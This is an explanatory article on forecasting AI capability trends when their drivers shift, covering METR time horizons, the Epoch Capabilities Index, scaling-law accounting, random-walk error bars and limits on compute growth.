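# Forecasting how long a capability trend will continue when its main driver changes

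## Capability trends and what drives them

A capability trend is the change over time in some measure of what the best AI systems can do. A few of these trends have been close to straight lines for years, and many forecasts of AI progress do little more than extend them. Each trend depends on inputs such as training compute, better algorithms, data and researchers. The mix of inputs can change while the slope stays the same, and a forecaster then has to decide how much to trust a slope that the earlier mix produced.

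The best-known case is the length of software tasks that AI models can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems' capabilities, measured a task's length by how long human experts took to do it. The length of task that the best models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In the first years of that period, developers made their gains mainly by training larger models on more text. From late 2024 they relied more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems, and on letting models reason at length before they answer. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) called the METR trend "surprisingly smooth", given that the source of the gains had probably shifted.

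In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi pointed out that OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text after its first training phase, hardly moved between GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025). thezvi concluded that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later training stages and the shift to reasoning. Some of the flatness may be an artefact, since OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during that time and tested on a small amount of held-out data. Still, gains from the first training phase appear to have stalled for most of three years while capability kept rising.

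### Measures of capability

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates it. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages their successful times; for the rest, it uses experts' estimates or completion times from quality checks. It runs the AI six times on every task, fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time, and finds the duration at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. The horizon is not the time the AI spends working, since AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, rather than being 50 per cent on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about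 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The time-horizon measure has two limits that matter for forecasting. First, METR (2026) warned that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation, because an AI that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways that take more work to fix. Second, the current task suite has too few long tasks, so METR regards readings above 16 hours as unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also state in their paper's title that AI R&D-relevant model capabilities "are improving rapidly" and "are getting harder to measure".

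The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, because most benchmarks saturate within a few years of their release, sometimes within months, and no single one spans a long trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty on one scale, so that models can be compared even if they never took the same test. On the ECI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI.

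During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. On its internal codebase, OpenAI reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its latest models. If those are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 37 per cent to 40 per cent and then to more than 45 per cent. OpenAI acknowledges that long chains of reasoning raise capability drastically without lowering the loss. The loss is therefore a poor measure of total capability, but a useful measure of how much pretraining contributes to it.

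### Log scales, growth rates and doubling times

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 minute to 10 is as long as the step from 10 minutes to 100. A quantity that grows by a constant factor each year appears as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. We can measure growth in log units, where one log unit is a rise of 1 in the natural logarithm, or growth by a factor of about 2.7. Doubling is a rise of 0.69 log units, so the doubling time in years is 0.69 divided by the growth rate. METR's doubling time of seven months corresponds to about 1.2 log units a year, or growth by a factor of 3.3 each year.

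Log units are also convenient because you can add them instead of multiplying factors. Redwood Research estimated that spending on training grows by a factor of 2.6 a year and the computation that a dollar buys by a factor of 1.35, so training computation grows by a factor of about 3.5 a year. In log units, the same calculation is 0.96 + 0.30 = 1.26.

Whether a trend looks straight depends partly on the unit of measurement. Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AIs than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on a logarithmic plot. A constant slope through that range need not reflect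 constant progress. The ECI avoids this particular problem because its scale is based on how difficult tasks are for models, not how long they take humans. Forecasters plot it on a linear axis and measure its trend in points per year.

### The drivers

A driver is an input whose growth raises capability. Training compute, the total number of calculations in a training run, is the driver outsiders can estimate most easily. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Effective compute is the product of the two, so a method that reaches the same performance with a third of the calculations triples it. According to Epoch AI, the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year.

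Data means the text used in pretraining and, increasingly, the environments used in reinforcement learning, which are tasks whose results can be scored automatically. Redwood Research argues against counting all data as part of algorithms, because a company that pays people to build environments accumulates a stock of them, much as it accumulates chips, and that stock does not act as a multiplier on training compute. Reinforcement learning uses compute, data and algorithms together, but forecasters often treat its compute as a separate input because developers can scale it separately from pretraining. Inference compute is the compute used when someone runs a finished model, for example to produce a long chain of reasoning before an answer.

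Research labour and the compute used for experiments contribute to capabilities indirectly, by producing better algorithms. A careful account includes either the algorithms or the labour and experiments behind them, since listing both would count the same gain twice.

### Scaling laws and the accounting identity

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to the size of one or more inputs. The usual form is a power law, in which the error rate ε falls in proportion to C^(−α), where C is compute and α is a constant. Each doubling of compute then cuts the error by the same fraction.

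*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) shows how such a law can produce the trend in time horizons. Suppose a task takes n independent steps and the model gets each one right with probability 1 − ε. It completes the whole task with probability (1 − ε)^n. Setting that to 50 per cent gives n ≈ 0.69/ε, or about 69 steps at a 1 per cent error rate and about 138 at half a per cent. The horizon is inversely proportional to the error rate, so it grows in proportion to C^α, and if compute grows exponentially, so does the horizon. The assumption of independent steps is crude, because a model that corrects a mistake can still complete the task, and Kwa and colleagues attributed part of the rise in time horizons to models adapting to their own mistakes.

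In that formula α is an elasticity: the percentage rise in capability from a one per cent rise in one input, with the others held fixed. Once a forecaster has an elasticity for every input, a simple identity connects them to the trend:

growth rate of capability = sum over all inputs of (elasticity × growth rate of that input)

Suppose capability is a product of powers, Y = K · C^a · A^b, where C is compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and K is a constant. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives g(Y) = a·g(C) + b·g(A), where g is the growth rate. If the elasticities a and b drift, the identity still holds at each moment with their current values. If the list leaves out an input, its contribution ends up in a residual, which is easily labeled "algorithms".

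The dominant driver is the input with the largest term in the sum, which is not always the fastest-growing input. For example, an input that grows 0.5 log units a year with an elasticity of 0.8 contributes 0.4 a year, while an input that grows three times as fast with an elasticity of 0.2 contributes 0.3.

The example below shows a capability trend that stays linear while its main driver changes, with growth rates in log units per year. The elasticities of capability with respect to compute and algorithms are both 0.5. They must be equal if algorithmic progress simply multiplies compute, as the idea of effective compute assumes.

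| Period | Compute growth | Its contribution | Algorithm growth | Its contribution | Capability growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 1.4 | 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| Later | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |

Capability doubles about every eight months in both periods, so a forecaster with only the capability plot could not find where one ends and the other begins. Compute supplies 70 per cent of the growth in the first period, and algorithms supply 75 per cent in the second. This change in mix matters if algorithm growth slows. If it drops back to 0.6 while compute growth stays at 0.5, capability growth falls to 0.55 and the doubling time lengthens to about 15 months. Under the earlier mix, an equal drop in algorithm growth, from 0.6 to slightly below zero, would have slowed capability growth by about as much, but a forecaster would have had far less reason to expect it.

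### Three kinds of switch

A switch is a change in which driver is dominant, whether or not the overall growth rate changes, and in the table the rate stays the same. In practice, reasoning models seem to have sped up most of the trends. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has grown by 14 points a year since September 2024, against 6 for models without reasoning. METR (2026), using an enlarged task suite, found a shorter doubling time since 2023 than over the whole period since 2019. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports a speed-up on three of four measures. It also notes that heavier reinforcement learning, more inference compute and visible reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other, so it is hard to tell which input became dominant.

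The table illustrates replacement, where one input's growth slows and another's speeds up to compensate. The trend then lasts as long as the new input can keep up its growth.

A new input can boost capability growth temporarily, because it often starts as a small share of the budget and can grow much faster than the budget during a catch-up phase. Reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate for this. The boost is limited, because an input that starts at 1 per cent of total compute can outgrow the total by at most a factor of 100, or 4.6 natural log units. If the elasticity of capability with respect to that input is 0.2, the whole catch-up phase adds 0.9 log units to capability, a factor of about 2.5. After that, the input can grow no faster than the budget.

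With feedback, greater capability raises the new input. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) counts coding agents among the inputs to AI research, alongside data, human labour and compute, and estimates that the agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October. Suppose each log unit of capability adds 0.2 to the growth rate of algorithms in the table's later period. Capability growth then rises from 1.0 to 1.35 after three years, and the line on the log plot curves upward. Diminishing returns to research would reduce this acceleration.

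Switches between drivers can look alike for a year or more. When Anthropic's models jumped ahead of their trend, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* weighed several explanations, including a one-off rise in training compute, which brings future capabilities forward but cannot continue at that rate, and AI making researchers much more productive. Todd doubted the second explanation. METR, which had access to internal data, favoured it in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR ruled out faster compute growth as the cause and attributed about 80 per cent of a roughly twofold speed-up to the use of AI. METR called that share very uncertain, and outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

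### Four ways to forecast across a switch

The simplest approach extends the overall trend line and ignores its causes. For the later period in the table, this gives growth of 1.0 indefinitely. A second approach projects each input separately and adds up their contributions. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) does this with a model in which investment in compute also contributes to algorithmic progress. Other forecasters fit curves that level off, because they expect each driver to run out eventually and the trend to slow unless another replaces it. The last approach models AI's contribution to its own development, so the growth of the inputs depends on the capability being forecast.

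## Forecasting by extending the overall trend

There are good reasons to think an overall capability trend is easier to forecast than the contributions of its individual drivers, so extending the trend without asking what drives it can be reasonable.

### Why the total can be steadier than its parts

Suppose four inputs each add an average of 0.3 log units a year to capability, with a year-to-year standard deviation of 0.15, half the average. If they vary independently, the total grows by an average of 1.2 log units a year with a standard deviation of 0.15 × √4 = 0.3, a quarter of the average. The total is then steadier, relative to its average, than any one input. This advantage disappears if the inputs rise and fall together, as they might if all four depended on the same investors.

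Developers also shift their spending between drivers. A company that gains little from a larger pretraining run spends its next billion dollars elsewhere, so when one driver has a weak year, another tends to have a strong one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described this pattern in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). He wrote that every so often developers change what they scale, or add a new kind of scaling to the old one, as they did with reinforcement learning.

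Forecasters used a version of this idea long before language models. In the late 1960s the physicist Robert Ayres drew "envelope" curves, which touch the S-shaped curves of successive technologies and keep rising as each technology levels off. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Ray Kurzweil similarly argued that computing kept improving as relays gave way to vacuum tubes, then transistors, then integrated circuits.

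Extending the overall trend also allows for drivers that nobody has thought of yet, because its slope reflects the rate at which new drivers have appeared in the past. A forecaster who listed the inputs to AI progress in early 2023 would probably have left out large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, and so would have assumed no growth from it.

Kwa and colleagues offer some evidence that the trend held through earlier changes in its drivers. When they fitted only the models of 2023 to 2025 and dropped the shortest tasks, the result agreed with the trend since 2019. They also point out that the trend is so steep that errors in the measured horizons change the forecast dates little. At one doubling every seven months, a tenfold error moves a date by less than two years. Even if every horizon were wrong by that much, in under a decade AI agents would still be able to complete tasks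 that take days or weeks if the trend continued.

### A random walk with drift

A straight line gives a central forecast but no error bars. *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2016) derives error bars by treating the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. The same model works for capability. Each year the logarithm of capability rises by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock that is independent of earlier shocks.

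Call the standard deviation of the yearly shocks s, and suppose the forecaster has m past yearly changes and looks h years ahead. Two errors arise:

- The h future shocks add up. Their variances add too, which gives h·s².
- The forecaster estimates the drift by averaging m past changes, so the estimate has a variance of s²/m. Multiplying the drift by h years multiplies this variance by h², which gives h²·s²/m.

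The standard deviation of the forecast error is the square root of their sum:

standard deviation = s × √(h + h²/m)

For a time horizon that doubles every seven months, the drift is 1.2 log units a year. With an illustrative scatter of s = 0.3, and m = 6 for the six years from 2019 to 2025, the standard deviation three years ahead is 0.3 × √(3 + 9/6) = 0.64. The 95 per cent range extends 1.96 times that, or 1.25 log units, on either side of the forecast, which is a factor of about 3.5 in each direction.

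| Years ahead | Central forecast | Standard deviation (log units) | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 times today's level | 0.32 | 1.9-fold either way |
| 3 | 37 times | 0.64 | 3.5-fold either way |
| 6 | about 1,300 times | 1.04 | 7.7-fold either way |

At this drift, a 3.5-fold error means the forecast is about a year early or late. Future shocks cause more of the error than uncertainty in the slope for forecasts up to six years ahead, and the slope causes more beyond that.

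The range is somewhat too narrow because six yearly changes are also too few to estimate the scatter precisely. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by using Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution. With m = 6, this widens the three-year range from 3.5-fold to about fivefold.

### How the time-horizon line has fared

Kwa and colleagues measured horizons from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. They fitted a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95 per cent interval of 166 to 240. They extended the line to 167 hours, a month of human working time, and got a central date of mid-2029, with an 80 per cent interval about two years wide. The random-walk formula gives an interval 1.7 years wide for the same forecast, although theirs came from resampling tasks, runs and models. They also noted that o3 lay significantly above the line,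 and that at the pace of 2024 and 2025 alone the month-long horizon would more likely arrive in 2027.

In January 2026 METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on its enlarged suite, Time Horizon 1.1. The long-run doubling time did not change, but the recent one shortened. The last column of the table extends each slope from 320 minutes, METR's January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025.

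| Models used for the fit | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth per year at the new rate | Month-long horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold | February 2027 |

The same method applied to the same dataset therefore gives dates almost a year and a half apart, depending on where the forecaster starts the line. Choosing a starting point amounts to taking a view on whether the switch to reinforcement learning permanently changed the slope.

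Some of the steepening came from the new tasks. METR's new estimates were 35 and 57 per cent lower for two versions of GPT-4, and 55 per cent higher for GPT-5. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and so a slightly different trend.

Later models were well above the seven-month line. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a 2026 post by a METR employee, estimated that the line implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of 2026. By 20 November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues published METR's newest update, the best models were at about twice that. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the frontier horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

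The random walk would have missed this. Starting from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, and with the drift and scatter used above, it gives a central forecast of 11 hours a year and a half later, with a 95 per cent range of 5 to 25 hours. Using Student's t distribution raises the upper end to 32 hours, still short of a 40-hour week. The comparison is loose because METR changed its tasks in between, but extending the long-run trend in 2025 gave a forecast that was too low by more than the error bars allowed.

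### The ECI frontier

The Epoch Capabilities Index provides a second trend to extend. Epoch AI estimated the rate of 14 points a year by fitting a straight line to the 13 reasoning models that set a record on release, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It built a 90 per cent prediction interval for the next record by refitting the line to 500 resampled versions of the index and adding the scatter of models around each fit.

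Epoch AI froze its data on 1 September 2026, so later records are a fair test of the trend line. In late August the line was at 165.0 and the best score was 162.5, from Claude Fable 5. Then GPT-6 Astra reached 169, and Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, set a record of 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November. The line's value for that week was 168.0, with an interval of 164.5 to 174.1, so the record was just inside the upper edge and about five months ahead of the line. Between late August and early November, the best score went from 2.5 points below the line to 6 above it, which is a reason not to read much into a single release.

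The line through the earlier models did much worse. Extended to November 2026, Epoch AI's line for models without reasoning reaches roughly 146, which is 28 points below the actual record, or two years of progress at the newer rate. Past switches left the trend intact in the METR data from 2019 to early 2025, but the trend in Epoch AI's data changed when reasoning models arrived.

The two measures agree reasonably well on the recent pace. According to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), a gain of about five ECI points corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon at 80 per cent success among the models that METR tested. At 14 points a year, the time horizon doubles every 4.3 months.

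### Measuring horizons above 16 hours

A forecast that extends a trend depends on the trend's latest points, and the latest time horizons are the least certain. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it estimated the model's time horizon at at least 16 hours, with a range of 8.5 to 55 hours. It also posted its warning about measurements above 16 hours.

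To put an upper bound on a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails, but the hardest tasks in its suite take people only about 30 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed an estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

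Longer tasks would solve the problem, but they are expensive. METR pays its testers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculated that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and that METR would have to find programmers willing to take weeks away from their jobs. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and relied on estimates for the rest. A systematic error in those estimates would distort the most recent part of the trend.

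Choices in the analysis also matter more near the ceiling. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent and changed earlier ones less, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). A 20 per cent cut is about a third of a doubling, or one month at the recent pace, so it hardly affects a forecast of when models will reach a given horizon. It matters more when judging from two or three releases whether progress has sped up.

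METR's November 2026 update adds tasks that take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Breaks in the trend

The random-walk formula accounts for scatter around a constant drift but not for a change in the drift. Suppose the drift rises from 1.2 to 1.9 log units a year, roughly the gap between METR's long-run rate and its rate since 2023. After three years the forecast would be 2.1 log units too low, a factor of eight, which is more than three of the formula's standard deviations. A forecaster who uses the formula's range without widening it is therefore assuming that no change of driver will change the drift.

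The line also doesn't show how long the trend will last, because it fits as well the day before a break as it does five years before one. If the substitution argument explains why the total has been so steady, the trend depends on whether budgets keep growing and whether developers still have something productive to move the money to, and the plot shows neither. Curve fitting addresses the separate question of whether the line has already started to bend.

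Kwa and colleagues expected training for agentic work and the automation of AI research to speed the trend up, and limits on compute scaling to slow it down. Their two-year interval for when the horizon would reach a month left out future changes in the trend and doubts about real-world relevance, which they said made up most of their uncertainty. The interval therefore reflects measurement noise, and it is a mistake to quote it as the uncertainty about the future.

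### Benchmark tasks and real work

Naam, a technology writer, argues that the benchmark line is misleading about both the current level of capability and its growth. Naam finds that, at 80 per cent success, AI models handle real tasks of about nine minutes inside Google and about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upwards for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks. The horizons Naam extrapolates from ECI scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart implied.

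A gap in level is unsurprising. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same issues, and METR's horizons come from people who, like those contractors, lack context. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that these testers were also a small and biased sample. Such errors shift the trend line up or down without changing its slope, unless they grow with task length.

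The slower growth is a more serious objection, but whether growth looks slower depends on the success rate used to define the horizon. OpenAI estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to those four numbers gives a 50 per cent horizon that grew from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 10 minutes in seven months, doubling every five months. The 80 per cent horizon grew only from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80 per cent estimates are rough because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than those in the data, but they would explain how Naam can see near-stagnation where others see rapid growth. On METR's benchmark the two horizons had risen together, with doubling times of 204 and 207 days.

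The switch to reinforcement learning may widen the gap between benchmarks and real work. Developers can apply it most easily to tasks whose answers a computer can check, and METR has mostly used tasks of that kind. In a list of limitations that METR published in January 2026, a main contributor to the time-horizon paper wrote that developers can turn anything software can grade into training material, so it is hard to build a gradable test that does not overstate real-world performance. In the November update, METR also tried tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful.

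According to the same list from METR, horizon estimates for a typical model can be off by about a factor of two in either direction, and by more for the newest models. It also includes the caveat that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude, and are 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision than for software. The author still stands by the slope of the long-run trend (one doubling every six to seven months) and its extrapolation to a month-long horizon in about 2030. But the author thinks any claim about horizons of months or years is shaky, because METR's tasks are self-contained and most human projects of that length require collaboration.

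## Forecasting from the growth of each input

Forecasters who use inputs assume that capability rises because compute, research effort and data grow, so the trend lasts only as long as that growth does. Unlike someone extending a trend line, they therefore have to consider whether anyone can keep paying for the inputs. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the compute used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, mainly because developers used larger supercomputers. By 2025 the largest had more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars and drew as much power as a medium-sized city. If the cost of such machines tripled every year, it would rise from $5 billion to more than $1 trillion within five years.

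In November 2025, Whitfill and colleagues turned this view into a full model in which all growth in the time horizon ultimately comes from growth in compute.

### From compute to time horizon

The model has four quantities:

- Y, the time horizon at 50 per cent success
- C, the compute a developer spends on training its models
- E, experimental compute, which researchers spend on trying out ideas
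- A, algorithmic efficiency, which multiplies training compute to give effective compute

The first equation makes the horizon a function of effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

The model leaves the shape of F open at this stage. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives

g(Y) = ε × [g(C) + g(A)]

where ε is the elasticity of the horizon with respect to training compute. This is the accounting identity with the same elasticity for both inputs.

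The second equation describes how algorithms improve. It comes from the economist Charles Jones's work on long-run growth, and economists call it an ideas equation:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ, with λ and β both positive

The exponent λ sets how much progress extra experiments bring. If λ is 1, twice the experimental compute makes algorithms improve twice as fast. If it is below 1, some of the extra experiments are wasted, for example because they duplicate others. The exponent β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the left side into the growth rate of algorithms:

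g(A) ∝ E^λ / A^β

As algorithms improve, the denominator rises, so the same experiments yield a smaller percentage gain. If a developer's experimental compute stayed constant, its algorithms would keep improving, but more slowly each year.

Now suppose experimental compute grows at a steady rate. While algorithms improve slowly, the numerator rises faster than the denominator, so g(A) goes up. While they improve quickly, the denominator rises faster and g(A) comes down. The two balance when λ × g(E) = β × g(A), which gives the steady state:

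g(A) = (λ/β) × g(E)

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress gets halfway to this steady state within months. The equation gives a half-life of 0.69 / (λ × g(E)), which is about seven months if λ is 1 and experimental compute grows 1.2 log units a year. If that growth halved, the half-life would double to 14 months, so a compute slowdown would affect algorithmic progress only after a delay. Redwood Research guessed that overall AI progress might lag a compute slowdown by two to three years.

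The last step assumes that developers split their compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions. C and E then grow as fast as their total, and the equations combine into

g(Y) = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g(E + C)

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon and compute both grew at steady rates. If those rates were constant, ε was constant too, so F must be a power law and horizon growth must be a fixed multiple of compute growth.

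In OpenAI's data the two lines have nearly the same slope, so the multiple is close to 1. Suppose the horizon and compute both grow 1.2 log units a year, so the horizon doubles every seven months. If compute growth halves to 0.6, horizon growth also halves, and the doubling time becomes 0.69 / 0.6 = 1.15 years, or 14 months. A month of work (167 hours) is 4.4 log units above a two-hour horizon, which takes 3.7 years to cover at the old rate and 7.4 at the new one.

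The model assumes that more compute leads to better algorithms. A switch in the main driver from training compute to algorithms therefore makes little difference to the forecast, as long as the total keeps growing. Research labour does not appear in the ideas equation, so the model also rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve algorithms at an accelerating pace without more chips.

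### A test on two families of models

If elasticity is constant, then among models that share the same algorithms, a plot of log horizon against log training compute should be a straight line with the same slope for every family. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because each family comes in several sizes that the developer trained in nearly the same way. They inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores. They also measured the Llama models directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

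The 30 data points spanned about four orders of magnitude of compute. With a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark, a shared slope explained most of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906).

The points level off somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained its 8-billion, 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter models on the same text, which left the largest with too little data for its size. Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this by replacing each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same pretraining loss, according to a standard scaling law. This raised the R² to 0.949.

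The estimated slope was about 0.454, so ten times the compute gives a horizon about 2.8 times as long. If training compute grows fourfold a year (1.39 log units), it contributes 0.63 of the 1.2 log units by which the horizon grows each year, and algorithmic progress must account for the other 0.57. Dividing 0.57 by the slope gives algorithmic progress of about 3.5-fold a year. Whitfill and colleagues reached the same figure from their own data, with a 95 per cent interval from twofold to 37-fold. The sixfold estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is well within that interval.

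Whitfill and colleagues do not consider this test decisive. It covers only two families, and the points still curve a little after the adjustment. Any other theory with a constant elasticity would also pass. The test also holds algorithms fixed, so it cannot show whether experimental compute determines how fast algorithms improve, which is the more debatable half of the model. Both families date from 2024, before developers scaled up reinforcement learning on reasoning, so the slope mostly measures the return to larger pretraining runs.

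### The forecast from OpenAI's compute plans

To get dates from the model, Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's research and training compute from 2018 to 2025, using its tax filings and data from Epoch AI. For the years to 2030, they used OpenAI's own spending projections, as reported by The Information. They assumed that spending would keep growing after 2030 at its 2029–2030 rate and that chips would keep getting cheaper at the historical pace. In this projection, compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

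The model then forecasts 50 per cent reliability on month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 for the simple trend line. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years.

Longer horizons and higher reliability are delayed more because they are further away when growth slows. Suppose the horizon is two hours in 2025 and grows 1.2 log units a year until 2028, then 0.6 a year. It reaches 73 hours in 2028. A horizon of one month of work is 0.8 log units beyond that and arrives about eight months later than it would have without the slowdown. A horizon of one year of work, or 2,000 hours, is 3.3 log units beyond it and arrives 2.8 years late. The 80 per cent horizon is always shorter than the 50 per cent horizon, so it has further to grow at the slower rate to reach the same length.

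The forecast is also sensitive to the slight bend in the Llama and Qwen data. When Whitfill and colleagues let the elasticity fall as compute rises, the delay for a week-long horizon grew from two years to seven. They therefore treat their main forecast as a lower bound on the delay if returns to compute diminish and an upper bound if returns increase.

A year later, the 2033 date looks much too late. The best models in METR's November 2026 update had horizons of about 40 hours, 1.4 log units short of a month. Even if growth had dropped to 0.6 log units a year then, month-long tasks would arrive in the first half of 2029. The projected compute slowdown had not yet begun, so it cannot have caused the error. The horizon grew faster than the forecasting model's fixed multiple of compute growth.

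### What limits the growth of compute

The model depends on a forecast of compute, and a compute trend can also break. Epoch AI has published much of the work on this, estimating when each thing developers need for more compute will run short.

Training runs should soon stop getting longer, removing one source of growth in training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the duration of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs of more than about nine months are probably not worthwhile, and on the current trend developers will reach that limit around 2027. Epoch AI also estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Without longer runs, it would have grown about 3.6-fold a year.

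Power has kept up so far. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI also finds that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. These rates imply that computing power per watt rises about 1.4-fold a year. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects power in the United States to be no problem and thinks the main constraint by 2030 will be the output of ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips.

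The supply of chips already looked tight in spring 2026. Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* quotes a SemiAnalysis analyst who said there were too few chips to fill the data centres under construction. The price of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip launched in 2022, had risen by about 30 per cent since November. Local opposition and lawsuits had blocked or delayed an estimated $156 billion of American data-centre projects in 2025.

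Some of the past growth in AI chips came from switching existing factories to AI, as Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) points out. Before ChatGPT, chipmakers were already producing close to 100 million graphics processors a year, mostly for video games. That shift can happen only once. In May 2025, Redwood Research guessed that AI chips took about 15 per cent of chip factories' capacity. Fewer than three doublings from that level would use all of it, and further growth would need new factories.

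New factories take years to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* compares the time that each scale of investment requires between planning and use:

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
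| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year to lead times. Investors are likely to want returns from one step before they pay for the next, so longer lead times slow further scaling. In 2025 Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI's stock of compute, then worth over $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year, would reach a trillion dollars around 2030 on the existing trend, but only around 2035 with longer lead times. Epoch AI recognised that lead times might shrink. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, compared with a typical one to two years.

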